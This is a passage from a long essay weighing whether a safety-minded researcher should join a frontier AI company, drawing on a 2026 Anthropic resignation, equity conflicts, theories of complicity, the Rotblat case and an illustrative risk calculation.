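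He told Axios for *Scoop* that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. Giving up the equity made it harder to dismiss him as self-interested. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that it would have to, because a company under pressure to race ends up cutting corners or skipping steps in its oversight.

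Evan Hubinger then publicly confirmed Coxon's account of what people at Anthropic believe, and gave his own estimate of the danger. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that senior employees tend to be more worried than junior ones. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) argues that Congress listened to Coxon, after ignoring earlier warnings from people such as Leike and Sutskever, because Hubinger, a senior colleague still at the company, backed him up. It quotes no lawmaker who says so, but the explanation is plausible. Coxon got attention by giving something up, and Hubinger could vouch for him as a current employee. Without that support, it would have been easier to dismiss Coxon as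 one unhappy former employee.

Staying also hurts credibility. The critic in the online debate said that people in policy circles often assume company staff don't believe their own warnings, because staff who believed them would behave differently. Hubinger's post is a better answer to the doubt about what staff believe than to the doubt about how they behave.

The direct effects of leaving also depend on the job. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic lost someone who made its models more powerful, though it could probably replace him. If the researcher resigned from an alignment job, the company would lose safety work, so her departure would have to have a greater public effect to be worthwhile.

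### What had changed by December

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the political reaction was broader than the reaction to earlier warnings from company staff, and that it drew in lawmakers who aren't often forceful in debates about AI.

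It is much harder to find a law or a company decision that he caused. The News International credits his letter with getting three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, to work on the same bill. But The Korea Times reports that Thune said in July, well before the resignation, that his work on the bill had long been under way. Six members of the House also proposed compulsory security audits that month. So Coxon didn't start the senators' bill, though he may have made it more urgent.

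The week after he resigned, US senators were discussing whether developers should have to show that they take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that any such law was unlikely to pass, because Trump had suggested he wouldn't sign new rules for AI.

In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and in one exit poll more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The poll question did not separate fear of powerful AI from anger about electricity bills, so we can infer little from it about Coxon's influence. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found support in both parties for compulsory risk rules for frontier developers, but described the scope and timing of any law as uncertain because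 government was divided. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the form of any law was still unclear on 1 December.

The companies also acted soon after Coxon resigned. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules the next day, and Amodei published his first essay on slowing down four days after the resignation. Both pointed mainly to the speed of AI progress and to what their agents had done that summer. Coxon might have affected the timing, but nothing public shows that he did.

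The researcher who resigned from Anthropic never claimed that his resignation alone would slow the race, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. On 9 November he told an audience at Stanford that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave. He thought he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research, and he didn't rule out going back. Ten days later he told AFP that there wasn't enough time for safety research and that only political action would slow the companies down, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

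His uncertainty is reasonable. Anthropic has been moving capabilities researchers to safety work, so he might have been able to change jobs without leaving. But as one more safety researcher, he probably wouldn't have drawn so many people's attention to the dangers of AI. The next person to resign can't count on the same audience, because part of the story was that Anthropic's staff had rarely done this before.

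### What shares and salary do to judgment

All these kinds of influence depend on the employee still wanting to use them. When Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic, a commenter asked why he felt comfortable taking equity, since he would be helping to decide how Claude should behave and might conclude that further training was unsafe. The commenter thought that making sure such a conclusion wouldn't cost Carlsmith a huge sum of money was a basic precaution.

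An Anthropic employee who holds equity replied that their shares hardly affected their decisions. They could not recall ever thinking about the shares when they argued internally for something that would cost the company money. They thought their social circle, their secure and prestigious job, and the pleasure of being in the know influenced their judgment more. Another reader objected that people don't notice everything that influences them, and the employee agreed that outsiders had reason to be sceptical.

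Even if friends distort judgment more than shares do, that isn't a reason to accept the shares too. One commenter likewise concluded that staff should refuse the shares and also plan how to deal with their colleagues' influence.

Promising to give the money away doesn't remove the conflict either. According to the Anthropic employee, the company gives charities three shares for each one that early staff donate, on up to half of their equity. It matches later staff one for one, on up to a quarter. Suppose an early employee has $4 million in shares and pledges half. Charities would receive $2 million from her and $6 million from the company. If she then supports a safety decision that halves the share price, she loses $1 million of her own money and the charities lose $4 million. If she cares deeply about those charities, she may find the decision harder than a selfish colleague would.

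Carlsmith decided to accept the equity for now and keep reviewing the decision. He wanted to be able to donate, but also to support his family, fund his own projects and have more freedom in his career. Career freedom is a fair argument for high pay, since savings make it easier to resign. But this applies only to money an employee already has. Shares that will vest in two months are a reason to stay until then, and probably to stay on good terms with the company.

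Most of Coxon's former colleagues became multimillionaires when Anthropic listed its shares in November, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). The listing should make it easier for staff to sell, so those who worry about their own bias have less excuse for keeping all their shares.

Commenters under Carlsmith's post disagreed about whether a warning is more or less believable when the speaker owns shares in the company. One said a warning might be more credible if it would cost the speaker money. Another thought this worked only among colleagues, who all stand to lose money too. Outsiders can't easily tell what is good for the company, and many already suspect that talk of extinction is a form of marketing.

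Coxon's experience supports the second commenter. He had given up his Anthropic equity but kept his OpenAI shares. When a Stanford professor asked why, he called them "blood money" and said he liked money. People ridiculed him online, and within days he promised to give the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations.

### Colleagues, silence and apparent approval

Carlsmith worried that working at Anthropic, among people who think alike, would change his beliefs. He had already published his main views on AI, which would make any change easier to notice, and he planned to stay in touch with people who disagree. But he wouldn't promise to learn nothing from his new colleagues. An employee who becomes less worried may have absorbed the company's view or may have seen good evidence, and the two can feel the same to the employee.

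Before he joined, he also negotiated his freedom to write. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write about AI in general if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He acknowledged that social pressure, confidential information and lack of time might still keep him quiet, and said he would consider it a strong reason to leave if they did.

A written agreement may not be enough. Another participant in the online debate, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, remembered a vague fear of speaking publicly, even when leaving OpenAI would hardly have mattered to him. He suggested that employees look for actions so reasonable that the company would clearly be in the wrong if it fired them, and the firing would help make their point.

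Well-known safety researchers can give a false impression just by joining a company, because people may then trust it more than the researchers do. Carlsmith published his reasons partly to prevent this, and stated that he didn't endorse all of Anthropic's past behaviour. Most employees never publish such a statement, and politicians are unlikely to read it if they do. The critic thought that alignment researchers' apparent approval helped allow the race to continue, and that they therefore shouldn't give it lightly.

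### Untested precautions

The proposals for protecting an employee's independence mostly concern money and the conditions for leaving. Carlsmith intends to keep his spending low enough that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose their value. He also considers whether companies should pay safety staff entirely in cash, at the same total value as before. This would make staff less dependent on the share price without making safety jobs less attractive than capabilities jobs. Asking staff to refuse equity without replacing it would mean a very large pay cut, and might push people who care only somewhat about safety into other work. Staff paid in cash could still lose their salary by annoying a manager, so the change would remove only part of the pressure.

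It is hard to decide in advance when to quit. When Wiblin asked Karnofsky what would make him halt development if he ran an AI company, Karnofsky wouldn't name a level of capability. He said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, his decision would depend on whether a pause would persuade others to act or just make them laugh. An employee has the same problem, since the value of resigning depends on who else would speak up. But she can choose conditions that she will be able to observe, such as being ordered to withhold a dangerous result or having her requests for computing power refused for six months. A friend outside the company could keep a list of these conditions and ask her about them.

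None of these precautions seems to have been properly tested. The people who adopt them are probably more independent than average to begin with, so their later behaviour is weak evidence that the precautions work. Vesting dates could provide a better test. If employees criticise their companies much more often in the months just after their shares vest than in the months just before, they were probably keeping quiet because of the shares. Companies could check this, since they know the dates and much of the criticism is public.

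## Whether it is right to take part in work one thinks harmful

Suppose the researcher decides that the company does harm, but that she would do more good than harm by working there. A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, would tell her to take the job unless she could do more good elsewhere. Many other people think she might still have a reason to refuse, because she would be helping with something wrong.

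### George and the keener chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist in poor health with small children, can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but the colleague answers that the research will go on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a rival without such scruples, who will probably do the work more keenly.

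Utilitarians are consequentialists who aim at the greatest total wellbeing. Williams argues that they have to tell George to take the job and find that answer obvious. He thinks the answer is wrong, because each person is especially responsible for what he does himself. Utilitarians hold George equally responsible for what he fails to prevent, so they think he must work on weapons because his rival is keen to. But if George has built his life partly around opposing such work, he can't drop that conviction whenever other people's plans change which choice produces the most wellbeing and still act from convictions of his own. Williams therefore calls the demand an attack on George's integrity.

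Consequentialists reply that the people the weapons would kill have more at stake than George does. If the rival's keenness would lead to a thousand deaths, refusing the job for the sake of integrity looks self-indulgent. That charge is a little unfair, since George is thinking about weapons and not his own purity, but the number of lives surely matters. Williams doesn't deny this. In a companion example, Jim can save nineteen of twenty captives by shooting the other one himself, and Williams thinks he probably should.

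A consequentialist can also support George's refusal. 80,000 Hours' general guidance on such choices, *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, points out that consequentialists don't kill one person to give his organs to five others, mainly because the indirect harms would leave everyone worse off. Taking George's job could also do indirect harm, because a chemist who lets a colleague talk him into making poison gas may agree to something worse later.

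The point about integrity applies less to the researcher than to George. Preventing an AI catastrophe is her own project, and she would do good by doing the alignment job well, whereas George would do good mainly by doing his work less keenly than his rival would. A safety-motivated employee on a pretraining team is closer to George's position, and so is an alignment researcher whose deepest conviction is that nobody should build these systems yet.

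### Masks, recruits and people who never agreed

Suppose that George would work only on gas masks and antidotes. He would no longer be making weapons, and his masks might save many lives. But an army with good masks can use gas with less danger to its own soldiers, so the masks could also make an attack more likely. It would matter whether the laboratory kept the design for one army or gave it to everyone who might need a mask. The researcher's alignment work raises the same difficulty if it makes the company willing to release a model it would otherwise have withheld.

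George's presence might also help the laboratory recruit. If two hesitant chemists join the weapons team because a known opponent of chemical warfare works there, he has helped to make the gas even if he never works on it himself. He could reduce this effect by staying out of the laboratory's publicity and telling applicants what he thinks of the weapons, much as Carlsmith published his reservations about Anthropic.

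The people the gas endangers never agreed to the risk. Consent often makes a harm acceptable. A poker player can take a friend's money because the friend chose to play, and a surgeon can risk a patient's life because the patient accepted the risk. Hardly anyone outside the AI companies has accepted the risk that their models will kill everyone. Carlsmith thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk.

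The people in danger have not consented, which is a stronger objection to the laboratory than to the man who makes the masks. If the laboratory will carry on regardless, they would presumably want it to have good masks. They might even want George on the weapons team, if they believed what his colleague says about the rival. But they can't check the story, and George could only guess at their wishes, with his need for a salary possibly biasing the guess. The researcher has the same reason to distrust her guess that the public would want her to join.

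### Complicity and its degrees

*On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017) defines complicity as contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. People who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, and each bears full responsibility for it. Someone who only pardons a wrong that is wholly in the past, for example, is not complicit, because the pardon doesn't help to cause it.

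A person can be complicit in a wrong without wanting it to happen. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, an article on fertility medicine that uses Lepora and Goodin's account, gives the minimum conditions for complicity. The person must act voluntarily, and she must know, or be at fault for not knowing, that she is contributing and that what she is contributing to is in some way wrong.

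The researcher can't be complicit unless the company is doing wrong. The most likely wrong is building systems that could kill people who never agreed to the risk. Carlsmith thinks a wiser and better coordinated world wouldn't allow any company to do this yet, but he doesn't think it follows that Anthropic should shut down alone. Someone who believes that Anthropic's participation makes everyone safer may deny that the company is doing wrong, and therefore that its employees are complicit.

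*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their 2013 book, sets out how they assess blame:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Badness is how wrong the main act is. Responsibility depends on how freely the helper acts and how much she knows. Contribution depends on how essential her help is, how close it comes to the harm, whether she can undo it, and whether she makes the plan or only follows it. Shared purpose is how much she wants what the wrongdoer wants.

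Suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1, and that badness and responsibility are both 1. An employee who contributes 0.1 and shares none of the purpose has a blame score of 0.1. One who contributes 0.5 and shares 0.2 of the purpose scores 0.7. If a gunman forces the second employee to help, her responsibility and blame both fall to 0. Nobody can measure these factors, so the formula is more useful as a checklist than as a calculation.

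If knowing about a danger makes people more to blame for contributing to it, safety-motivated employees bear more blame than colleagues who do the same work but think AI is harmless. Those colleagues avoid blame only if their ignorance is reasonable, which is hard to claim at a company where senior staff publish their estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI.

An alignment researcher can contribute very directly to the harm, since a company may be unable to release a model until her team has fixed a problem with it. The release may no longer be wrong if the fix works, but if the fix hides the problem, she has made an essential contribution to a dangerous release. She need not want the company to win the race, though any stock she holds in it may give her a reason to.

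A safety researcher at a racing AI company is a little like a doctor whom torturers ask to treat their victim. Treating the victim may assist the torture, but refusing would abandon a patient. In *The Tortured Patient*, Lepora and Millum argue that complicity counts against an action but that other reasons can outweigh it, so the doctor should sometimes help. One difference is that the victim may be able to say whether he wants treatment, while the researcher can't ask everyone AI endangers whether they want her help.

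A security engineer bears less blame. She is like a guard at George's laboratory, who protects its business but also keeps poison gas away from thieves. The company shares her aim of keeping the weights safe, but the aim isn't wrong. Most of her contribution ends when she leaves, whereas an alignment researcher can't take back a technique that everyone has learned. The engineer would be more to blame if her work included looking for staff who warn outsiders about dangers.

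A pretraining researcher helps to make the dangerous technology itself, so she may be more than complicit. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* treats consultants who install a biometric database so that an oppressive government can track innocent people as full participants in the wrong. A safety-motivated employee might answer that she regrets the race and only goes along with it, which would make her complicit but not a full participant. That answer becomes less convincing the harder she works to help the company win.

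An engineer who thinks her work is harmful can't clear herself of blame by pointing out that someone else would otherwise have had her job. An assassin who fires still makes what Lepora and Goodin call an essential contribution to the killing, even if a second sniper was standing by.

Lepora and Goodin accept that complicity can be the lesser evil, as when aid workers supply a warlord because people would otherwise starve. But they think it is better to admit to contributing to a wrong than to deny it because one's intentions are pure. An employee who admits her contribution has a continuing reason to look for a job where she would contribute less to the wrong.

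### If everyone in her position reasoned the same way

One pretraining researcher may make little difference, but other people probably reason the same way she does. An adviser in the 80,000 Hours survey thought it would have a good cultural effect if all conscientious people refused to do capabilities work until alignment was in better shape, and that each person who accepts such work undermines that effect. Another thought it unacceptable to publish capabilities advances or make AI look very profitable while nobody has a plan to stop AI from destroying the world.

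Some decision theorists have a stricter version of this idea. In their example, identical twins are held in separate cells, and each can betray the other for a shorter sentence. They think so alike that both will make the same decision. Each should therefore stay silent, even though neither can influence the other. If AI developers resemble the twins, a developer that wants everyone to stop should itself stop.

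Carlsmith's reply, like Karnofsky's, starts from the developers who would race regardless. These developers don't reason as Anthropic does, so Anthropic can't conclude that they would stop just because it would. He mentions that one could instead ask what they would do if they had better views, but finds this less natural. He is right to be wary, because asking that question won't slow the developers down.

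This is a good reply for a company but a weaker one for an employee. Other people who fear AI probably reason as she does and so would follow the same policy, since many of them have read the same essays and asked the same organisations for advice. Some of them work for companies whose leaders would race regardless but still need engineers.

Suppose that 1,000 people work on pretraining, that 150 of them would follow a policy of refusing such work, and that the companies could replace half of those who refused. The companies would have 75 fewer people. If progress depended only on the number of people, a two-year project would take about two months longer, and each of the 150 would account for less than half a day of the delay. But the companies would also lose 150 employees who worry about the danger and might speak up.

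The same policy would do more harm in alignment, where people who fear a catastrophe probably make up a larger share of the staff. If all of them stayed away, developers who race regardless would have weaker safeguards. Carlsmith's reply is therefore much more convincing for the researcher's alignment job than for a pretraining job.

The test also depends on how she describes the policy. She might describe it as taking any job that does good on balance, rather than as helping companies race. But people make mistakes when they apply that policy. Suppose that 100 candidates each consider a slightly harmful job, and that each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it to be good. About 20 of them will take the job in good conscience. A rule against jobs of this kind would prevent those mistakes, though it would also keep people out of any that were good. The rule makes most sense where the jobs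 are usually harmful and high pay tempts people to think otherwise.

The adviser who wanted conscientious people to refuse saw a similar problem with teams. The adviser thought a cautious team could do capabilities research responsibly in private, but that if several teams believed this of themselves, the most overoptimistic one would do the damage. If five teams each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them makes that mistake.

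### The physicist who left the bomb project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, faced a choice much like George's. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalls realising in February 1939 that splitting uranium atoms could cause a huge explosion. He believed that scientists shouldn't work on such weapons, but worried that German scientists had fewer scruples. After Germany overran Poland, he began research on a bomb in Liverpool because he thought that only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using one.

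Early in 1944 Rotblat joined Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb. He soon saw that building a bomb took so much effort that Germany was unlikely to succeed. He was unhappy there, but stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. In March he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. In emails late in his life, which The New York Review of Books described in 2005, Rotblat said that the remark shocked him but wasn't why he left. He left when he learned, late that year, that Germany had no large-scale bomb project.

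In *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, Rotblat's biographer Brown (2025) considers the circumstances "far more complicated" than Rotblat's own moral account of them, though no less noble. For one thing, the head of the British team thought Rotblat's return to Liverpool would clearly benefit British nuclear physics.

Many of the others had also joined because they feared a German bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he wrote 40 years later, Rotblat explains why they stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right, and these scientists put off any debate about using the bomb until after the test. Others thought using it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He says most scientists had no moral scruples and left the decision to others.

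The people who stayed had lost their original reason and found new ones. The same could happen to someone who joins an AI company because a less careful rival is ahead and, once the company has taken the lead, stays because the work is fascinating. Rotblat was protected to some extent because his reason depended on a belief about Germany that could turn out to be false. Someone who joins a company to work on safety could write down a similar belief on her first day, such as that no law yet restrains the company's rivals, and ask herself what she will do if it stops being true.

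Rotblat's departure had little chance of changing anyone's mind, because he had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat showed that the file was worthless, but he still had to make the promise. Coxon, by contrast, could explain his resignation from Anthropic publicly. Los Alamos tested the bomb less than seven months after Rotblat left. His influence came later, through the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

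The comparison with AI fails in at least two ways. Germany, the rival Rotblat feared, turned out not to be building a bomb on any scale, while the AI companies' rivals keep releasing new models. The bomb also did what its designers intended, so Los Alamos had little need for anything like alignment research, and Rotblat's job was closer to a pretraining researcher's than to a safety researcher's.

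The researcher who chooses the evaluator might feel closer to Max Born and Lise Meitner. Marnham notes in *Shadow of the Bomb* that these two leading physicists refused to have anything to do with the bomb. Their refusal looks better because Hitler never got one, but they couldn't have been sure at the time that he wouldn't. Rotblat wrote that he couldn't guarantee he would act differently if a similar situation arose.

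### How much more good than harm

80,000 Hours advises people by default not to take a job that directly causes significant harm, even for the sake of a greater good. Such a job may violate people's rights. It may also do hidden harm, such as making similar jobs respectable or wearing down the employee's character. People who expect very large benefits have usually overestimated them, especially when they would profit from the job themselves. Nobody can be certain that only consequences matter, and fewer than a quarter of the 931 philosophers in one survey accepted or leaned towards that view. There is also often a similar but harmless job that does almost as much good.

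The advice allows exceptions. 80,000 Hours' rough impression is that many people would permit a serious harm if the benefits were 100 times as large. Consequentialists might permit it at 10 times, and people with strict moral rules might require more than 1,000 times. If the harm is only a side effect, two to five times may be enough. It also matters whether the people harmed agreed to it, and whether anyone is exploiting them.

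The researcher's invented figures, 10 units of safety and 6 of harm, give a ratio of only 1.7, so the job would fail even the most lenient of these tests despite doing more good than harm. She could raise the ratio by leaving out any harm that a substitute would have done anyway, but 80,000 Hours sees a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work oneself, even if someone else would otherwise do it.

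But these ratios may not apply to her case, because they come from examples in which one person suffers so that others benefit, as when a surgeon kills one patient to save others with his organs. An AI catastrophe would threaten the same people her alignment work protects. An operation with a 1% chance of killing a patient is worth having if it removes a 2% chance of death, even though the benefit is only twice the harm. Similarly, if her work lowers everyone's risk on balance, she doesn't need to lower it 100 times as much as she raises it. The higher ratios make more sense for harm to particular people who get nothing in return, such as the victim of a criminal who uses the company's model.

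80,000 Hours has listed weapons development among jobs that probably do too much harm, which would count against George's job, but it warns that the list is guesswork. It is also wary of people joining a harmful industry to improve it. It gives the example of someone who works at a factory farm for a year to publicise the conditions, which it finds more acceptable if her own job doesn't involve hurting the animals. By that reasoning, alignment and security jobs are easier to defend than pretraining, even if the person's intentions are equally good in all three.

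One critic, who claimed to have worked on Wall Street for more than three decades, objected to taking a harmful finance job and donating the pay. He thought the people who packaged mortgages into securities had done more damage than they could repair by giving away everything they had ever earned. 80,000 Hours estimated that someone who earns $200,000 in an average finance job and gives a quarter of it to an effective charity does more than 50 times as much good as harm. They could both be right, because 80,000 Hours was describing an average job and accepts that some executives did far more harm before the financial crisis. Similarly, an average for all the staff of an AI company would be a poor guide to its pretraining jobs.

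Carlsmith thinks parts of the AI safety community have been too fastidious about safety work that might speed up AI. When he asks whether it can be right to work for a company that does net harm, he relies mostly on an intuition that people he knows and respects, who do safety work at such companies, are doing the right thing. This is weak evidence, since they could be making an honest mistake.

Others hold that it is always wrong to speed up AI while nobody has a plan to make it safe. Applied strictly, this rule would forbid a lot of alignment research, including the early work on human feedback. They could accept this and tell the researcher to join the evaluator. Or they could allow work that speeds up AI only as a side effect, but then they would need to say how large the side effect may be, and so they too would be weighing harm against good.

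## Weighing the two: a calculation and the positions it separates

To weigh the harm of the company job against its good, the researcher has to put both in the same units. The chance of a catastrophe will do, since safety work lowers it and lost time raises it. The job reduces the risk overall if

b > f × a × h

Here b is the risk that her safety work removes, and a is the number of days by which a full-time capabilities job would bring dangerous AI forward. Her own job causes only a share f of that acceleration, and each lost day adds h to the risk. Both the benefit and the harm should exclude whatever someone else in her job would have done anyway.

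A job that passes this test is better than staying at home, but the researcher has been offered the evaluator job too, so the company job also has to reduce the risk by more than that job would.

### One worker among 5,000

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 5,000 people build frontier AI and she would join them for three years, or 1,095 days. One person is 0.02% of that workforce. If 1% more staff speeds up progress by 0.3%, one more capabilities worker speeds it up by 0.006%. Over three years, that brings dangerous AI forward by 0.066 days, or about 95 minutes.

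Suppose also that a year's delay would cut the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. Each day of delay would then cut the risk by about 55 in a million, and a full capabilities job would add 0.066 × 55, or 3.6 in a million, to it.

Someone more pessimistic might think that 1% more staff speeds up progress by a full 1%, and that a year's delay would cut the risk by 10 percentage points. On those assumptions, the same job shortens the time available by 0.22 days. Each day lost adds 274 in a million to the risk, so the job adds about 60 in a million.

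Her alignment job would speed up AI less than that. If f is 0.2, the job adds 0.7 in a million to the risk on the lower numbers and 12 in a million on the higher ones. If her safety work removes 10 in a million, the job clearly reduces the risk on the lower numbers and slightly increases it on the higher ones, although she does the same work in both cases. For a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people, even 10 in a million comes to 80,000 deaths on average.

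Averages like these leave out rare discoveries. One adviser in the 80,000 Hours survey imagines an employee whose insight would bring general AI forward by six months, and thinks that telling her employer would probably do net harm. If each year of acceleration adds 2 percentage points of risk, six months adds 1 point, which is 1,000 times what the researcher's safety work removes. So a 1 in 1,000 chance that she makes and shares such a discovery would cancel all the good she does.

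### Adding the race

So far the example treats the companies as one pool of workers and leaves out the rivalry between them. Competition could add to the harm if rivals speed up in response to her work, or if her employer or its rivals cut safeguards.

If each day her employer gains leads rivals to make investments that bring dangerous AI another day closer, her job does twice as much harm. But if her employer hires her away from a rival that can't replace her, the total harm may hardly change.

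Safeguards can suffer even if nobody speeds up the whole industry. The company might use half of her safety gain to take more risk, adding 5 in a million to the risk. Her work also changes the gap between the leader and the runner-up. Suppose her employer has a quarter of the 5,000 workers and its ideas don't leak. She is then a larger share of the company's staff than of the industry's, and her alignment job moves the company 0.05 days relative to its rivals on the lower response to staff, or 0.18 days on the higher one. If losing a 100-day lead would make the leader careless enough to add one percentage point to the risk, each day of lead lowers the risk by 100 in a million.

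The table adds each of these effects separately to the harm from acceleration. The benefit of her safety work is 10 in every row, and a negative harm is a further benefit.

| Effect added | Cost per million, lower numbers | Cost per million, higher numbers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 12 |
| Rivals match the acceleration | 1.4 | 24 |
| The company spends half her safety gain | 5.7 | 17 |
| She joins the runner-up and narrows the gap | 6.0 | 30 |
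| She joins the leader and widens the gap | −4.5 | −5.5 |

She should take the job in every row if the lower numbers are right, but only at the leading company if the higher ones are.

The figures in the last two rows are modest compared with what the Armstrong model implies. In that model, at full enmity, a leader that was 0.30 ahead chose a safety level of 0.30. If that lead corresponds to 100 days, each day changes the risk by 0.3 percentage points, and a shift of 0.05 days changes it by about 160 in a million. Her choice of company would then matter 16 times as much as her safety work. This depends on the leader using its lead to be more cautious, and there is little public evidence of how much real companies do that. She therefore knows least about the input that could easily outweigh all the others.

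### How weak the estimates are

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives some theoretical support to the assumption that progress responds less than proportionally to staff. In its mathematical model, slowing research delays the arrival of powerful AI less than proportionally. That favours a figure below 1%, but the model concerns total research, and one company's hiring could work differently. Christiano's guess about his own effect on the arrival date is also more than 60 times the lower figure for one capabilities worker.

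*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* estimates that one additional career in safety lowers existential risk by 49 in a million. The estimate assumes that 350 people already work on safety, that the ideal number is 100,000, and that reaching it would lower the risk by 20 percentage points. Each newcomer helps less than the one before. A logarithmic curve, on which every doubling of the workforce does the same amount of good, gives nearly the same figure. If 3,500 people now work on safety, that curve gives only 5 in a million. A career is also usually longer than the researcher's three years. The paper describes its models as "extremely naive and simple", which seems fair.

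A second model in the same post assumes that 10% of safety workers have 90% of the impact. If so, and the average is 10 in a million, the figure is about 90 in a million for each worker in the most effective tenth and about 1 in a million for everyone else. Everyone would then pass the test if the lower figures for harm are used, but only the top tenth would pass with the higher ones. The researcher can't be sure which group she would be in, though someone who has supervised her probably has a better idea than she does.

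### What a day of delay is worth

The value of delay is harder to estimate because nobody has seen a comparable delay. According to an online poll in which people could forecast the risk for different arrival dates, earlier surveys didn't seem to have covered how the risk was related to the arrival date. Answers to one of the poll's questions included 3% and 28%.

In another online exchange, one writer put the chance of an AI takeover at about 30%. He thought a well-timed two-year pause would cut that by a third to a half, or 5 to 7.5 percentage points per year of pause. The pause would start when AI systems could do all the safety research, and only if they would otherwise become vastly more capable within a year. He thought people might then have two years at that stage and put 70% of their effort into alignment, rather than a few months and about 7% by default.

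The person he was answering doubted that a one-year pause would achieve much, because safety researchers learn from new systems and their use in the world, and a pause would interrupt this learning. The writer replied that people could keep putting existing AI to new uses during the pause, and that a very fast transition would leave no time to learn from experience anyway.

These figures are for a deliberate pause at the most valuable moment, when most researchers have turned to safety. A few minutes lost in an ordinary working year are probably worth less.

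But some alignment work can't wait for that moment. One of the advisers surveyed by 80,000 Hours imagines a problem that takes 20 years to solve without general AI and 10 years with it. If humanity survived only five years after inventing general AI, researchers could solve half the problem in that time, but they would have to solve the other half in the ten years before. For problems like this, lost days matter even if they are lost early.

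*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a more formal estimate in terms of cumulative hazard, the danger added up over time. A cumulative hazard of H means a 1 − exp(−H) probability of disaster, so a hazard of 0.5 is a 39% chance. In the main version of the model, a month's delay at the start of takeoff, the period in which AI rapidly becomes more powerful, lowers the hazard by 0.117, which would cut a 39% chance of disaster to 32%.

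That is nearly as much in a month as the gloomier example assumed for a year. Each day would be worth about 2,500 in a million, and even assuming the lower response to staff, the harm from the alignment job would be 33 in a million, so the job would fail the test. But this estimate applies only if the time she takes away comes from the start of takeoff, not if she moves the whole schedule forward by 19 minutes (a fifth of the 95 minutes for a full capabilities job) and takeoff lasts as long as before.

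The value of a month's delay also depends on how people use it. If companies move their research computing power to safety, safety knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast and the month lowers the hazard by 0.255. A delay that begins late in takeoff is worth less, and one that begins after about month 16 does harm. By then the model in use is already dangerous, so pausing is risky too, and there is little danger left for new knowledge to prevent. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also allows for the opposite pattern, closer to Christiano's view, in which stronger models make safety research more productive and later months become more valuable.

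Delay can even be harmful from the start. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* distinguishes state hazard, the danger of remaining in the present situation, from step hazard, the danger of moving to a more powerful system. If all the danger is state hazard and safety knowledge grows at a constant pace, a month's delay only adds a month of exposure. The same is true if safety research produces no knowledge. Both models therefore depend on assumptions about how productive safety research is, so they can't settle a disagreement on that point.

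Other dangers also continue while the world waits. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reports the surprising result that it could easily be rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few percent, though it calls any such estimate very speculative. Selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk, so in this model too, better safety techniques don't always reduce the risk.

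### Whether only people alive today count

The test counts only the risk of catastrophe, but people also die while waiting for medical advances that AI might bring. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Counting only people who already exist, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. One reader tried his model with a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 5% a year. The best choice was to launch when the risk was still 32%, although waiting a few decades would have brought it close to zero.

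The writer who favoured a two-year pause also calculated when delay is worthwhile if only living people count. He thought a takeover would be about as bad for them as the death of three-fifths of humanity, and supposed that each year of delay does as much harm as the death of 0.5% of humanity. On those figures, delay is worthwhile if each year lowers the chance of a takeover by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If each year lowers it by 2 points, delay is still worthwhile, but h is about 40% smaller than in the example. Below about 0.8 points, h is negative, so speeding up AI is a benefit of the job.

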